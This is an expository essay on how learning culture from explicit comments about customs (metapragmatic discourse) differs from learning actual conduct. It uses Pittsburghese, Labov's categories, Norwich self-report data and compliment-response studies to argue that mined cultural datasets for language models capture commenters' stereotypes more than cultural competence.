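# Learning culture from metapragmatic discourse: why it tends to yield stereotypes rather than usable competence

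## Describing a culture and taking part in it

Metapragmatic discourse is explicit talk about how people speak or behave, and about what that conduct means. Examples include "Midwesterners say pop" and most of what a guidebook says about local customs. Knowing a lot of such talk is different from being able to get by in the place it describes. A visitor to Japan may have memorised a list of customs, including the rule against tipping, and still misjudge when to speak and whom to thank. A resident might not be able to write down half of that list, yet behaves appropriately without thinking about it. This difference now matters in practice to people who build language models, the programs behind chatbots, because much of the data they use to teach and test these models on culture resembles the visitor's list.

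Few real people fit either role exactly, but some come close. In Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, the local accent flattens a vowel, so that "downtown" sounds like "dahntahn". */aw/ Goes Dahntahn* (Johnstone, 2007) describes three of the more than 100 people Johnstone and her colleagues interviewed there. Esther R., born in 1917, used the flattened vowel every time in her interview. She also said that Pittsburghers had no particular accent, and she could not tell the two pronunciations apart when she heard them in the sentence "I bought a house". Jason E., born in 1987, is the describer. He said he did not speak "Pittsburghese", as people now call the dialect, but he defined it as if reciting from a dictionary and then performed it. His first four attempts at the vowel were wrong, and he got it right only after Johnstone pronounced it for him.

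Anyone collecting statements about Pittsburgh speech would get plenty from Jason and almost nothing from Esther, though her speech is the better example of it. The case has limits. Jason is a native, not a visitor, and 57 per cent of his own vowels were flattened, which Johnstone attributes mostly to how fast he talks. People also probably find it harder to observe their own accent than a habit like tipping.

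### Talk about conduct, and the conduct

Pragmatics studies meaning that a listener has to work out from the situation. Urban (2006), in *Metasemiosis and Metapragmatics*, gives the example of someone who says "My, but it's chilly in here!" to a person sitting beside an open window. The words describe the temperature, but the listener understands them as a request to shut the window. Metapragmatic signs are signs about how to interpret such meanings. Many ordinary words are signs of this kind, such as Urban's example of the verb "to cajole", which names a way of persuading people with flattery or hints of a benefit, without promising anything outright.

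In *Metapragmatic discourse and metapragmatic function*, Silverstein (1993), the anthropologist who brought the term into use, also distinguished explicit talk about conduct from the broader task of framing it, which people often do without words. For example, an audience takes a threat shouted on stage as part of the play, although nobody says that it is. Only the explicit talk matters here, because researchers can search for it and copy it into a dataset.

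Silverstein was concerned with language. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025), a position paper on how researchers try to give language systems cultural knowledge, extends his idea to statements about beliefs and customs in general. So "Midwesterners say pop", a comment about a word, and "nobody tips in Japan", a comment about money, both count as metapragmatic discourse. Enacted practice is what people say and do in a situation, whether or not anyone comments on it. Examples are a woman in Minneapolis asking the waiter for a pop and a diner in Tokyo paying the exact bill and leaving.

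A sentence can describe a culture and take part in it at the same time, since a remark about manners is itself conduct. In *What's the Magic Word*, Gleason, Perlmann and Greif (1984) recorded dinner in eight middle-class Boston-area families with a child of three or four. An exchange involving a politeness formula came up every 3.75 minutes on average. Only 28 per cent of the parents' formulas were the ordinary please and thank-you that the occasion called for; they used the rest to teach the child manners. One father was rude even as he stated a rule of politeness, telling his son, "You don't get any until you say the magic word, wise guy."

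In the recordings, parents also enforce a rule that they do not follow. When a girl said "Please gimme milk", her mother insisted on "Please, may I have more milk?", although parents in the study often used the rejected form themselves, as in "Eat your egg, please". A guest who took the mother's rule as a description of how the family talks would be wrong about the adults. *You don't touch lettuce with your fingers* (Blum-Kulka, 1990) examines comments like hers in Israeli, American and American immigrant families. Its title is grammatically a statement of fact, but a child at the table would be expected to take it as an order.

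Johnstone's third speaker, Dennis C., heard the flattened version of "house" and said that it "sounds horrible", using the same flattened vowel in "sounds". He then decided that the pronunciation belonged to "hillbillies" and was not local.

Urban argues that talk of this kind shapes a culture as well as reflecting on it, because people use it to judge and influence one another. As data, an online thread about tipping in Japan therefore records both claims about Japan and the behavior of people who post in threads about Japan.

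### Cultural competence

The resident has what linguists have long called communicative competence, and the visitor lacks it. Goebel (2007) recounts in *Reimagining Communicative Competence* that for the anthropologist Dell Hymes, the term meant knowing when to speak, to whom, where and in what manner. A list by the linguist Saville-Troike, reproduced on the history of English blog hellog (2013), also includes knowing when to stay silent.

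Zhou and colleagues start from John Gumperz's definition of communicative competence as knowledge of the conventions, linguistic and otherwise, that speakers need in order to start a conversation and stay involved in it. In *Communicative Competence*, Gumperz (1997) had actual speakers in mind rather than the idealised speaker of Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Goebel quotes at length an earlier passage of his, in which Gumperz explains that people build up these conventions over long experience of dealing with one another, as friends or at work. The conventions do not match ethnic groups or languages one to one, which makes them hard to list by country.

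Later researchers, in Goebel's account, came to treat competence less as a possession and more as something people learn by taking part, with some direct coaching from more skilled members. The Boston dinners fit this description. Comments on manners do help children acquire them, but the mother made hers while her daughter was asking for milk, and she rejected each wrong version on the spot. A sentence about manners copied from a web forum usually comes without a real request to practice on or anyone to correct mistakes.

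Cultural competence is the ability to respond suitably in a cultural setting, which includes knowing when not to adapt. Zhou and colleagues split it into two demands on a language system. The system should be adaptive, meaning that its output changes with the cultural context. Someone in Osaka who asks how much to tip a waiter needs a different answer from someone in Chicago. The system should also be discerning, meaning that it adapts only where people want it to. If the person in Osaka asks for help with a spreadsheet, remarks about Japan are of no use. Zhou and colleagues give the subtler example of dialect speakers who want software to understand their dialect but not to answer in it.

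Adapting to a user's culture often involves a trade-off. A system that adapts at every hint of a user's background will end up treating people as typical of their country, while one that never adapts will give everyone the answer that suits whichever culture dominates its data.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish both demands from coverage, meaning how many cultures a system handles and how many aspects of each. They read the stated limitations of 57 papers on culture and language systems from 2022 to 2024. The most common limitation, in 40 per cent of the papers, was that the work covered too few cultures. A longer list would address that limitation, but it would not help a system judge when an item on the list is relevant.

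### Two senses of "stereotype"

Discernment includes avoiding stereotypes, but the word "stereotype" has two senses. In the everyday sense, a stereotype is a generalised belief about a group that people apply to its members with little regard to variation or context. Zhou and colleagues explain that the sociolinguist William Labov used the word more narrowly, for the linguistic forms that people openly discuss. Labov's sense extends easily to habits, and it doesn't imply that what people say about the form or habit is false or unkind.

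"Dahntahn" is a stereotype in Labov's sense. Examples of Pittsburghese decorate mugs and T-shirts, and many Pittsburghers do talk that way. The social sense of "stereotype" applies when a listener hears the vowel and assumes the speaker is uneducated, as Johnstone found some people in the city do. At a meeting for unemployed Vietnam veterans, an invited speaker warned Dennis C. and the others that nobody who talked Pittsburghese would get a company job in Pittsburgh.

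The two senses are connected. Eckert (2012) points out in *Three Waves of Variation Study* that once people have noticed that a feature of speech goes with a group, outsiders can use it to call up stereotypes of that group. Linguists explain the connection through indexicality, the way a form or habit points to a social fact such as where the speaker comes from. The two senses are still different, and the case against learning culture from comments depends on that difference.

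Zhou and colleagues write that work which mines cultural facts from metapragmatic discourse "can only learn stereotypes", using Labov's definition of a stereotype. In that sense the claim is close to true by definition, because a collection of comments contains the things people comment on. They add that they are not dismissing the usefulness of these datasets. In the social sense of "stereotype", the claim would be a much more serious criticism, and proving it would take evidence about how accurate particular generalisations are and what a system does with them when it interacts with an individual. A reader who confuses the two senses will wrongly think that Labov's definition already supplies this evidence.

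A statement such as "Germans are punctual" could go into a dataset of cultural knowledge or into a dataset of stereotypes, which some teams collect so that developers can check whether a system repeats them. Of the 57 papers, 14 per cent list as a limitation that stereotypes may have got in among the cultural knowledge.

### Where a language model meets culture

Language models are exposed to cultural material at four points. By far the largest body of it is in the pretraining text, the web pages, books and other writing from which a model learns to predict what comes next. This text includes both descriptions of a culture and writing by people taking part in it. For example, it contains posts about how Japanese people behave, as well as letters, arguments and shop reviews in which Japanese people interact without explaining their culture.

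Developers use a smaller collection of data for further training, called fine-tuning, and explicit description makes up a much larger share of the cultural datasets built for it. Several teams have mined social media and the wider web for statements about named groups. Zhou and colleagues observe that the results tend to follow a single template, in which people in a given cultural group widely accept a given belief. Other researchers have a language model write the culturally relevant scenarios instead.

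The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. A researcher may name a country in the prompt and ask the model to fill in a values survey as people from that country would. A user may unintentionally reveal their background through a place name or a turn of phrase. Finally, benchmarks are tests made up of questions with agreed answers, many of them multiple-choice questions about cultural facts.

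Zhou and colleagues' argument applies most directly to mined fine-tuning data and to tests in the same form, which consist mostly of descriptions of culture. It is less clear how far the argument extends to pretraining, because pretraining text also contains a lot of writing in which people take part in their culture.

They argue that a system which learns about cultures from comments on them learns mainly how the commenters see the world, and only incidentally about the cultures. Such data omits whatever nobody remarks on. A collection of remarks, however large, is therefore no substitute for cultural competence, which they understand as taking part in a process rather than knowing a set of facts.

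## Why comments on a group's habits reveal the commenters' views

Zhou and colleagues base their argument on indexicality. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called a sign an index when it points to something by occurring alongside it, as smoke does with fire. Words can do this while also naming things. Someone who orders a "pop" is asking for a fizzy drink, but an American who overhears may also guess that the speaker grew up in the Midwest, because people on both coasts mostly say "soda".

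The guess involves two facts that are easy to confuse. Midwesterners use the word "pop" more than most other Americans do, and Americans believe that Midwesterners say "pop". Zhou and colleagues write out each fact as a dataset might record it. In the first record, the group is Midwesterners, who accept that "pop" is the word for the drink. In the second, the group is Americans as a whole, who accept that Midwesterners prefer "pop" to "soda". The habit is a first-order index, and the shared belief about it is a higher-order one.

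The belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is cruder than their actual habit. Josh Katz's maps of American speech, covered in The Christian Science Monitor's *American speech mapped, in vivid color*, show "pop" prevailing in the Upper Midwest and as far west as eastern Washington. But people in Milwaukee, much of the rest of Wisconsin and a sizable area around St. Louis say "soda". The habit may also be changing while the belief stays the same. Michigan Public's *Is saying pop passé?* (2025) begins by noting that Midwesterners have long preferred "pop" and asks whether they still do. Even if they all switched to "soda", other Americans could go on joking about "pop" for decades.

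### From habit to emblem

In *Indexical order and the dialectics of sociolinguistic life*, Silverstein (2003) called these levels orders of indexicality. As Johnstone explains the idea, a link between a form and a group can always give rise to another at the next level up, because people may notice the first link and attach a meaning to it. She traced the flattened vowel of "dahntahn" through three levels.

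In the close-knit immigrant neighborhoods of early twentieth-century Pittsburgh, people attached no social meaning to a local vowel sound because everyone around them used it. A linguist could have found that it was characteristic of southwestern Pennsylvania, especially of working-class men. Later, as some Pittsburghers rose in social class or moved around the region, they began to hear a difference. Those who could vary the vowel might use it less to sound educated and more to sound like working-class men, even if they couldn't explain what they were doing. From the 1960s, people began to include the vowel in lists of local words and comic performances of local character. The name "Pittsburghese" appears to date from 1967. A woman who left the city in the mid-1960s and returned after 2000 found that a sound she associated with the nearest working-class neighborhood now stood for Pittsburgh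 as a whole.

Labov had drawn a similar distinction in the early 1970s. He called a form an indicator if its frequency differs between social groups but speakers do not adjust it to the occasion. A marker also differs between groups, but speakers use it more or less often as their speech becomes more careful. A stereotype is a form that people openly discuss. The three terms match Johnstone's three levels fairly well.

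| Labov's term | The vowel in Pittsburgh | Do people's comments reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Working-class men flatten it most, and nobody notices | No |
| Marker | Speakers flatten it less when they want to sound educated | Seldom |
| Stereotype | People print "dahntahn" on mugs and argue about it | Yes |

Many features of a dialect never become stereotypes. Johnstone (2013), in *The History of Yinz and the Outlook for Pittsburghese*, describes the children of Pittsburghers who had risen socially. They probably avoid "dahntahn", but they keep the local rounded vowel in "not" and the vowel-like "l" at the end of "school", because neither has come to sound typical of Pittsburgh.

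Sometimes a habit and a comment on it occur seconds apart. In September 2007 Johnstone walked past three supermarket employees on a break. One of them called the other two "yinz", the local plural of "you", without seeming to think about it. Another ignored what she had said and replied, "Yinz. Yes, that's Pittsburgh." A program that searched for statements about Pittsburgh would keep the reply and discard the remark that prompted it.

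### The argument about mined data

Zhou and colleagues apply this theory to the teams that mine cultural facts from the web. Their argument has four steps:

1. The "facts" that these teams collect generally have the form "in group G, belief B is widely accepted".
2. The teams take them from overt comment, in which people state what a group does or believes.
3. Overt comment records higher-order indices, the beliefs that commenters share about a group's habits.
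4. The data therefore show mainly how the commenters see the world, and they leave out whatever nobody comments on.

Suppose that 200 Americans living in Tokyo post on a forum about culture shock, and most of them mention that nobody tips. A team turns the posts into a record stating that people in Japan widely accept that one does not tip. The record describes people in Japan, but the posts are evidence of what Americans on that forum widely believe about Japan. If the posters are right, the record will still be true, but the number of posts can't establish that, because it may reflect how surprising the custom is to Americans.

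Zhou and colleagues first claim that such work "can only learn stereotypes", but a little later they write that it studies "primarily" the stereotypes of the people who produced the data, and "only incidentally" the cultures those people discuss. The softer claim is easier to defend, and it allows for mined data to contain some information about those cultures.

### Who talks about Pittsburgh

The history of Pittsburghese best supports the argument, because Johnstone could find out who was commenting and why. When the steel industry shrank drastically in the 1980s, huge numbers of young Pittsburghers had to leave, many for the South and Southwest. Personal computers and then the web became widely available soon afterwards, and the emigrants used them to keep in touch with home and to discuss how people there talk.

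Living elsewhere affected which features of Pittsburgh speech the commenters noticed. Southerners say "y'all" where Pittsburghers would say "yinz", so anyone who moves between the two regions hears the contrast all the time. In an online forum in 2002, a participant who lived in Georgia, "the land of ya'll", advised the others to try a few years among the "y'allers" if they wanted to appreciate the Pittsburgh word. A study of online talk about Pittsburgh speech, on the website of the American broadcaster PBS, found that participants favored features that made them nostalgic and features that were easy to compare with the speech in their new homes. A list of Pittsburgh words by someone in Georgia therefore partly reflects how people in Georgia speak.

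Technology also affects whose voices people hear. Johnstone (2011), in *Making Pittsburghese*, examined newspapers, a website, a discussion board and a Wikipedia entry, and urged linguists to consider the medium's role in this. Esther R., who always used the flattened vowel and believed that Pittsburgh had no accent, would have had little to contribute to a discussion board about the accent.

Some of the resulting beliefs are wrong. Most Pittsburghers think that "yinz" is unique to their area, but people elsewhere in the Appalachian Mountains still use the word, though they often pronounce it more like "you-uns". It is a contraction of "you ones", which Scotch-Irish immigrants brought to America. A dataset that included the Pittsburghers' claim would accurately record their belief but misdescribe how Appalachians talk.

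A shared image can also outlive the conditions that produced it. In *'100% authentic Pittsburgh'*, Johnstone examines a T-shirt that describes Pittsburghers as friendly, generous and warm, fond of sports and celebrations, and supplied with beer, pierogies and chipped ham sandwiches. The shirt also spells "town" as "tahn" and "wash" as "worsh". Zhou and colleagues note that this style originally indexed the working-class, immigrant heritage of an industrial city, but many of today's residents work in health care or higher education. The higher-order index is flourishing even though the first-order link between living in Pittsburgh and belonging to that working class has weakened.

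Students and young professionals who move to Pittsburgh now learn to talk about Pittsburghese, and even to use bits of it, though they rarely hear anyone speak with the accent. Johnstone thinks they may not recognise it when they do. An interviewee in Pacific Standard's *Pittsburghese as Lingua Franca* recalls that the people serving as hosts at a G-20 summit in the city were told not to speak Pittsburghese but didn't know what to avoid.

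The same history is a reason not to treat all comments alike. The people who drew up lists of Pittsburghese between the 1980s and the early 2000s typically had childhood memories of the city and knew many people who spoke that way. Their lists contained famous items such as "dahntahn", but also less famous ones such as "still mill" for "steel mill" and "cahch" for "couch". The dictionary in *Yinzer Bible*, a book from 2012, seems to copy some entries from earlier lists. It defines "redd up" as "to get ready", though the phrase means to tidy. It also spells the vowel of "dahntahn" in four ways, which suggests to Johnstone that the compiler may not have been sure how it sounds.

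Both kinds of list consist of overt comment, and a program that gathered them together would have no obvious way to identify the better one. Counting how often each item occurred would favor whatever later compilers had copied most. The Pittsburgh case supports the claim that commenters' circumstances shape what they report. It does not support dismissing their reports, because the emigrants knew a good deal about Pittsburgh even though they were nostalgic and selective.

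Pittsburghese is one case, and Johnstone stresses that the circumstances that produced it have not come together anywhere else. But emigration, nostalgia and copying from earlier lists are common, so similar distortions probably affect online talk about many other places.

### One way of speaking, two uses

Even an accurate record of who speaks a certain way may not capture what the speech means on a given occasion. Chun (2007), in *The Meaning of Mocking*, draws on fifteen months of daily observation at a multiethnic high school near a military base in Texas. One student, a Filipina girl Chun calls Big Dog, sometimes ate lunch at a table of Korean immigrants. She told her friends that she would start speaking "broken English" there so the others at the table could understand her, and she gave an example: "Pass ketchup. Please."

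Linguists call this kind of adjustment accommodation. Big Dog's friends found the example funny, and the group was soon imitating a Korean student named Luke, with lines such as "I saw hot girl". Big Dog had left out "the" and "a" at the lunch table to be understood, whereas the group left them out to make fun of how Luke talked. Chun suggests that their friendship with him may have made the mockery more acceptable.

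Another student, Miss Thang, described explaining something to her Korean mother and telling her to relax. She first said "relax" with a Korean pronunciation, then with an English one, and finally tried "Body calm, calm". A classmate who said the same thing to a Korean student in the corridor could easily have been mocking him.

Chun distinguishes accommodation from mockery by how speakers present the style. Speakers who accommodate briefly adopt it as their own voice and treat it as worth using, while those who mock present it as someone else's voice and as inferior. The words may be identical, and a retelling can make the difference even harder to see, as when Big Dog's friends laughed at a sentence she had originally said to help. Chun's later article, *Speaking like Asian immigrants*, describes some of these performances as somewhere between accommodation and mockery.

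During the imitation of Luke, one of Big Dog's friends said, "They leave out all those little words in between." A team could most easily turn this sentence into a cultural fact, recording that Korean immigrants drop articles. That record might fairly describe some immigrants' English, but it would omit that fluent speakers at the same school also dropped articles, when they did so, and that doing so risked giving offence. A system that learned only the record could imitate an immigrant's English but could not predict whether the person would find the imitation helpful or insulting.

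Zhou and colleagues describe mined data as an attempt to construct an "indexical field". Eckert introduced the term in 2008 for the range of related meanings that a form can have, any of which may be prominent in a particular situation. A record that pairs a form with a group preserves only one of those meanings.

A longer record could do better if a team added fields for the setting, the people present and their relationship. "To a listener who has trouble following English" would be a useful entry. Zhou and colleagues write only that mined facts "generally" take the simple form, so this criticism weakens as the records become more detailed, but it still applies because the commenters choose which details to mention.

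### How well the steps hold up

Some teams do not rely on comments. *NormSage*, by Yi Fung and others, one of the papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, proposes a way to discover norms from conversations. In principle, such a system could identify an unstated norm from how the speakers treat one another. In practice, a language model that summarises a conversation between two Koreans may instead repeat something it has already learned from comments about Korea.

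Inferring higher-order indices from overt comments is also too hasty, because people comment on their own habits as well as on other people's. "I say soda" and "Midwesterners say pop" are both metapragmatic discourse, but the first describes the speaker's own habit. The Pop vs Soda Page, founded by Alan McConchie, collected a large number of such self-reports informally over the internet. It asked people which word they use and the zip code of the place where they learned their dialect. When the geographer Greg Plumb and his student Matthew Campbell mapped the answers, the map showed St. Louis as "the great bastion" of "soda" in the Midwest, according to the magazine Grit.

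A collection of remarks about Midwesterners would probably have missed St. Louis, because the popular belief makes no exception for it. The survey worked better because each answer was linked to the speaker's own location, and nobody had to generalise about anyone else. Self-reports can also be wrong. When a daughter told Johnstone that the neighbors said "yinz" constantly, her mother protested, "We don't use that!" and then conceded that she and her husband did not use it "too often". But errors in self-reports differ from those in a shared belief about strangers, so overt comments vary greatly in value.

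Beliefs about a group also carry some information about the group. Zhou and colleagues accept this, writing that higher-order indices can be useful because their meanings remain connected to the first-order ones they arise from. People put "dahntahn" on mugs because many Pittsburghers said it, and a stranger who knew only the mugs could guess better than chance how Pittsburghers talk.

Commenters' beliefs about a group's habits are also part of the culture. Johnstone describes a college student from another state who says "yinz" in a bar to show that he fits in. His Pittsburgher friend cringes, because the word sounds to him like an allusion to the uneducated Pittsburghers of the past. The student knows too few of the word's associations. In a late lecture, *The dialectics of indexical semiosis*, Silverstein argued that the talk about social life that circulates in a community influences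 how its members interpret signs in actual encounters. A system with data on how often Pittsburghers say "yinz", but not on the jokes about it, would misinterpret the friend's reaction.

The claim about omission is the strongest part of the argument. A collection of comments excludes uncommented habits by construction, as Zhou and colleagues put it, and a larger collection still excludes them unless the new comments come from people who notice different things. A woman born in the late 1920s told Johnstone that as a child she "never even heard" the word "yinz", although she and everyone around her used it. Half a century later, people who had moved away were discussing it at length. Outsiders and emigrants can therefore fill some of the gaps that residents leave. Habits that nobody notices, or that everyone considers too obvious to mention, remain missing.

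### What Labov's definition leaves open

The claim that mined data contain only stereotypes is close to true by definition in Labov's sense of "stereotype", so it doesn't show how often the records are wrong. The pronunciation "dahntahn" and the supposed word "red-up", meaning to get ready, are both stereotypes in that sense, but only "dahntahn" is accurate.

The Pittsburgh examples show that some comments are wrong, but not how often. Even a high error rate would not by itself show that the data are unusable, since the harm depends on how a system uses them. If someone asked a chatbot what Midwesterners call soft drinks, the answer "mostly pop, though many people around Milwaukee and St. Louis say soda" would draw on a stereotype and be helpful. But if the chatbot changed "soda" to "pop" in a letter by a user from Milwaukee, it would be applying the same stereotype to someone it does not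 fit.

Indexical theory gives a reason to expect certain errors in data mined from comments. Commenters tend to mention what differs from their own surroundings, so the data probably exaggerate differences between groups and understate what they have in common. People can also repeat a belief long after the habit has faded, so the data probably lag behind changes in behavior. Researchers can test these predictions, which makes them more informative than saying that the comments contain stereotypes.

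### Conduct in the training text

The argument is weaker for pretraining text than for mined facts, because much of that text is conduct. A blogger in Minneapolis who mentions buying a pop at a gas station provides first-order evidence without commenting on Midwesterners. With enough such posts and enough clues about where the writers live, a model could learn the regional pattern even if nobody had stated it. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite Michael Castelle's suggestion that modern language models are effective learners of systems of signs in general.

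They also treat text as a source of conduct when they discuss alternatives to mining facts. Their example is an exchange that the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton reported between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. Lupe asked Patricia in Spanish what she was looking at, and Patricia told her not to speak Spanish to her, "'cause your Spanish ain't all that". In Mendoza-Denton's interpretation, Lupe used Spanish to assert that she was Mexican, and Patricia was disputing her right to do so. Neither girl said that Spanish was a sign of being Mexican, but the quarrel only makes sense if both took it to be one.

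Patricia's reply is metapragmatic discourse because it comments explicitly on how Lupe speaks. A program extracting facts from it would find at most a low opinion of Lupe's Spanish, but someone who studied the exchange as a dispute could learn what the two girls had at stake. Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for similar disputes in online comment threads, the kind of material from which other teams extract statements. Their objection therefore applies to the extraction, and to tests that use the results, more than to the threads themselves.

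None of this shows that a model learns cultural competence from general text. Mendoza-Denton could interpret the quarrel because she also knew about the girls' posture, make-up and friends, and a written transcript would include little of that. People who rarely write online leave little record there of how they behave. Training text also mixes examples of conduct with descriptions of it, often on the same page.

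Labels may make the descriptions easier to find. When Johnstone asks older people in Pittsburgh what Pittsburghese is, they list words and phrases. Younger people do an impression of the "Yinzer", the stock working-class Pittsburgher, often leaning forward, raising their voices and sounding a bit aggressive. The impression is labeled with the city's name, while Esther R.'s ordinary sentences were not, because she never thought of them as Pittsburgh speech. A developer who asks a model to talk like a Pittsburgher might get something close to Esther's speech, but the wording of the request is much closer to the material about Yinzers.

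## How far people's reports match their conduct

People who live in a place don't necessarily describe its customs more accurately than a visitor would, even though they see them every day. Esther R., for example, used the Pittsburgh vowel all through an interview in which she said that Pittsburghers had no accent. Linguists and sociologists have tested reports like hers by comparing what people say they do with what they, or people like them, actually do. How well the two agree depends a great deal on the habit and on how the researcher asks about it.

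### What makes a habit hard to describe

In "The Limits of Awareness" (1981), Silverstein asked why speakers can describe some parts of their language much better than others. Most people can explain what "eel" or "crossbow" means, but few can explain what their tongue does when they say the word, or how their intonation changes with the listener. *The limits of thematization* (Zuckerman and Enfield 2023) explains that Silverstein thought three properties make a socially meaningful form easier to describe.

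One property that makes a form easier to report is unavoidable referentiality, which means that identifying the form also identifies an expression that refers to something. French speakers choose between "tu" and "vous" to suit the person they are addressing. "Vous" also refers to that person, so speakers can easily name it as what they chose. The "r" that some New Yorkers pronounce in "fourth floor" also has a social meaning, which Labov studied among department-store staff, but it doesn't refer to anything.

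A form is continuously segmentable if it is an unbroken stretch of speech. In "The man was walking", the word "walking" is easy to isolate, but the signal that the walk was still going on is harder, because it is split between "was" and "-ing", with "walk" in the middle.

Relative presupposition is the degree to which a form depends on something people can check independently. If someone says "this chair", a listener can look for the chair. When a shop assistant pronounces the "r" in "fourth", the sound helps establish what sort of speaker the assistant is, and the customer has nothing separate to check it against.

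Silverstein was writing about language, but customs also seem to vary in how easily people notice and describe them. A tip has a name and is easy to see. There is no common name for how long a guest waits before accepting a second helping, and a host notices the wait only when it is unusually short or long. If his idea extends to customs, forum posts about Japan will mention tips far more often than these pauses, even if misjudging a pause causes a visitor more trouble.

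Zuckerman and Enfield accept that Silverstein's properties predict a good deal, but they doubt that people lack awareness. In Lao, a tonal language, a syllable's pitch can change a word's meaning. Most speakers cannot easily refer to the tones, yet they make puns that depend on them, so they must hear the difference. In the Nakai–Nam Theun protected area of central Laos, where many villagers speak several languages and take pride in it, people readily discuss such differences as a contrast between "heavy" and "light" sounds. According to Zuckerman and Enfield, speakers who sometimes live only a few miles away are just as perceptive but lack an established way to draw one another's attention to the sounds.

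Comparing cultures by collecting people's comments can mislead, because two societies may share a habit but only the one with a word for it will seem to have it. People may also perceive things they don't report. Silverstein described a speaker who used an uncomplimentary form of a word and then insisted that she had not used it and did not recognise it. She may have been unaware of it, or she may have thought it rude to admit to it.

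### Asking people how they pronounce a word

Labov found a way to measure such errors in the 1960s. Many New Yorkers drop the "r" after a vowel, although pronouncing it carries prestige. He recorded how often people pronounced it in formal speech, then asked them which pronunciation they normally used. Peter Trudgill presents the results alongside his own from Norwich in *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English of Norwich*. Trudgill reports that Labov counted anyone who pronounced the "r" more than 30 per cent of the time as a user of it. Of the rest, 62 per cent said that they normally pronounced it. Labov concluded that most people heard their own speech in terms of the norm they were aiming at, and he did not think these speakers were lying.

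Trudgill surveyed a random sample of 60 people in Norwich in 1968, and half of them took a similar test. They heard 12 words, each in two or more pronunciations, and marked the one closest to their own. For "tune", some people in Norwich use a "y" sound after the "t", as in the prestige accent, and others say "toon". Trudgill compared the answers with each person's casual speech, with the dividing line at 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of men and women who claimed a more prestigious pronunciation than they used, a less prestigious one, or the one they did use.

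| Sound in words like | Men: more prestigious | Men: less prestigious | Men: accurate | Women: more prestigious | Women: less prestigious | Women: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tune | 0 | 6 | 94 | 29 | 7 | 64 |
| ear | 22 | 50 | 28 | 68 | 14 | 18 |
| road | 12 | 54 | 34 | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| gate | 22 | 28 | 50 | 43 | 0 | 57 |

Women who misreported their own speech mostly claimed to speak more like the prestige accent than they did, as the New Yorkers had, while men who misreported theirs mostly claimed to speak less like it. The sample is small enough that one woman accounts for about seven percentage points, but the men's errors were mostly in the same direction for all four sounds.

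The men's errors are also hard to reconcile with what people in Norwich said about their speech. They typically made remarks such as "I talk horrible". But when Trudgill pressed people who said they would like to speak properly, many admitted that perhaps they wouldn't, because friends and family would think them foolish, arrogant or disloyal. He concluded that working-class speech has a covert prestige for Norwich men, which they seldom express openly. This prestige extended to middle-class men. For the vowel in "road", 54 per cent of them claimed a less prestigious pronunciation than they used, the same proportion as among working-class men. Anyone who relied on comments about the Norwich accent would have recorded people criticising it and missed that many of the men wanted a stronger one.

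People were most accurate about "tune", where 80 per cent of the whole group chose correctly, compared with 23 per cent for "ear". That may be because the "y" in "tune" is either there or not, whereas the vowel in "ear" varies by degrees. But prestige can distort reports even of a sound that is easy to single out. The New York "r" is also either there or not, yet most of the people who seldom used it said they used it.

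Some of these errors may come from the test. Someone who says "tune" both ways has no correct answer to give, but Trudgill used a dividing line to assign them one. He also warns that the test used only a few words for each sound, and that a person might say "tune" one way and "Tuesday" another.

### Thank you, on paper and in person

People might report whole remarks more accurately than pronunciations, which are small details to notice in one's own speech. Researchers who study politeness often use a discourse completion task, a questionnaire in which respondents read a description of a situation and write what they would say. In *Studying compliment responses*, Golato (2003) gave Germans a questionnaire of this kind, with situations that matched those in her recordings of real conversations.

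*The Naturalized Role-play* (Tran, 2006) lists several differences between the questionnaire answers and the recorded conversations. Some people in the conversations ignored a compliment, but nobody did so on the questionnaire. Expressions such as "thank you" appeared on the questionnaire but never in the recordings. When Germans in the recordings agreed with a compliment, they always added "ne?", which means roughly "right?" and invites the other person to respond again. It appeared only once on the questionnaire, perhaps because people writing alone have nobody there to respond.

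Golato had compared two extremes, a written form and recorded talk, and Tran tested some methods in between. The participants were 74 Vietnamese university students in Australia with advanced English. Some filled in a questionnaire. Others gave spoken answers to scripted lines or acted out an open-ended conversation. In a fourth version, which Tran devised, students thought their job was to do things like give directions to a bookshop and offer someone a lift, while their partner slipped compliments into the conversation. None guessed afterwards what the study was about. Tran also took notes on 42 responses to compliments that Vietnamese speakers of English gave Australians in everyday life. The table shows the percentage of responses of each kind. A response could include more than one kind.

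| Response | Questionnaire | Scripted role-play | Open role-play | Role-play with distractions | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking | 84 | 79 | 48 | 24 | 21 |
| Disagreeing | 13 | 11 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Playing the compliment down | 15 | 18 | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Avoiding a reply | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

On the questionnaire, a student answered "What a nice car you've got!" with "Thank you," but in everyday life, when someone admired a student's car, the student said, "Not at all. It caused me a lot of trouble."

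Tran thinks the students had probably learned "thank you" as the proper English reply, and gave it whenever they could tell that the researcher was interested in compliments. Across the columns, the answers come closer to everyday talk as the purpose of the exercise becomes harder to guess, which supports this explanation. Tran's other observations support it too. Australians thanked the other person in 67 per cent of the everyday responses Tran noted, while Vietnamese people speaking Vietnamese did so in one of 49. The students thanked people more often than the Australians did when answering on paper, but in person they were much closer to the Vietnamese habit.

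The comparison is imperfect because different students took part in each version, the everyday compliments varied, and Tran, who was arguing for a new method, wrote them down by hand. Still, these weaknesses do not easily explain a difference as large as that between 84 and 21 per cent.

The format also kept people from reporting silence. They were expected to write something on the blank line, so nobody left it empty to show that they would have said nothing. Web text has the same limitation, because when someone lets a compliment pass in silence, there is usually no sentence to collect.

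The questionnaire measured the rule that the students had learned. Golato makes the related point that written answers indirectly reflect people's whole past experience of a language. Such answers would help someone writing a phrasebook but would mislead someone trying to predict what a Vietnamese student in Melbourne will say when a classmate admires her coat.

### Hotels that said no

In the best-known comparison of what people say with what they do, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple between 1930 and 1932, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong and the law restricted their immigration. They went to 67 places to stay and 184 restaurants and cafes. Only one of the 251 establishments turned them away, according to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt on the study and its critics.

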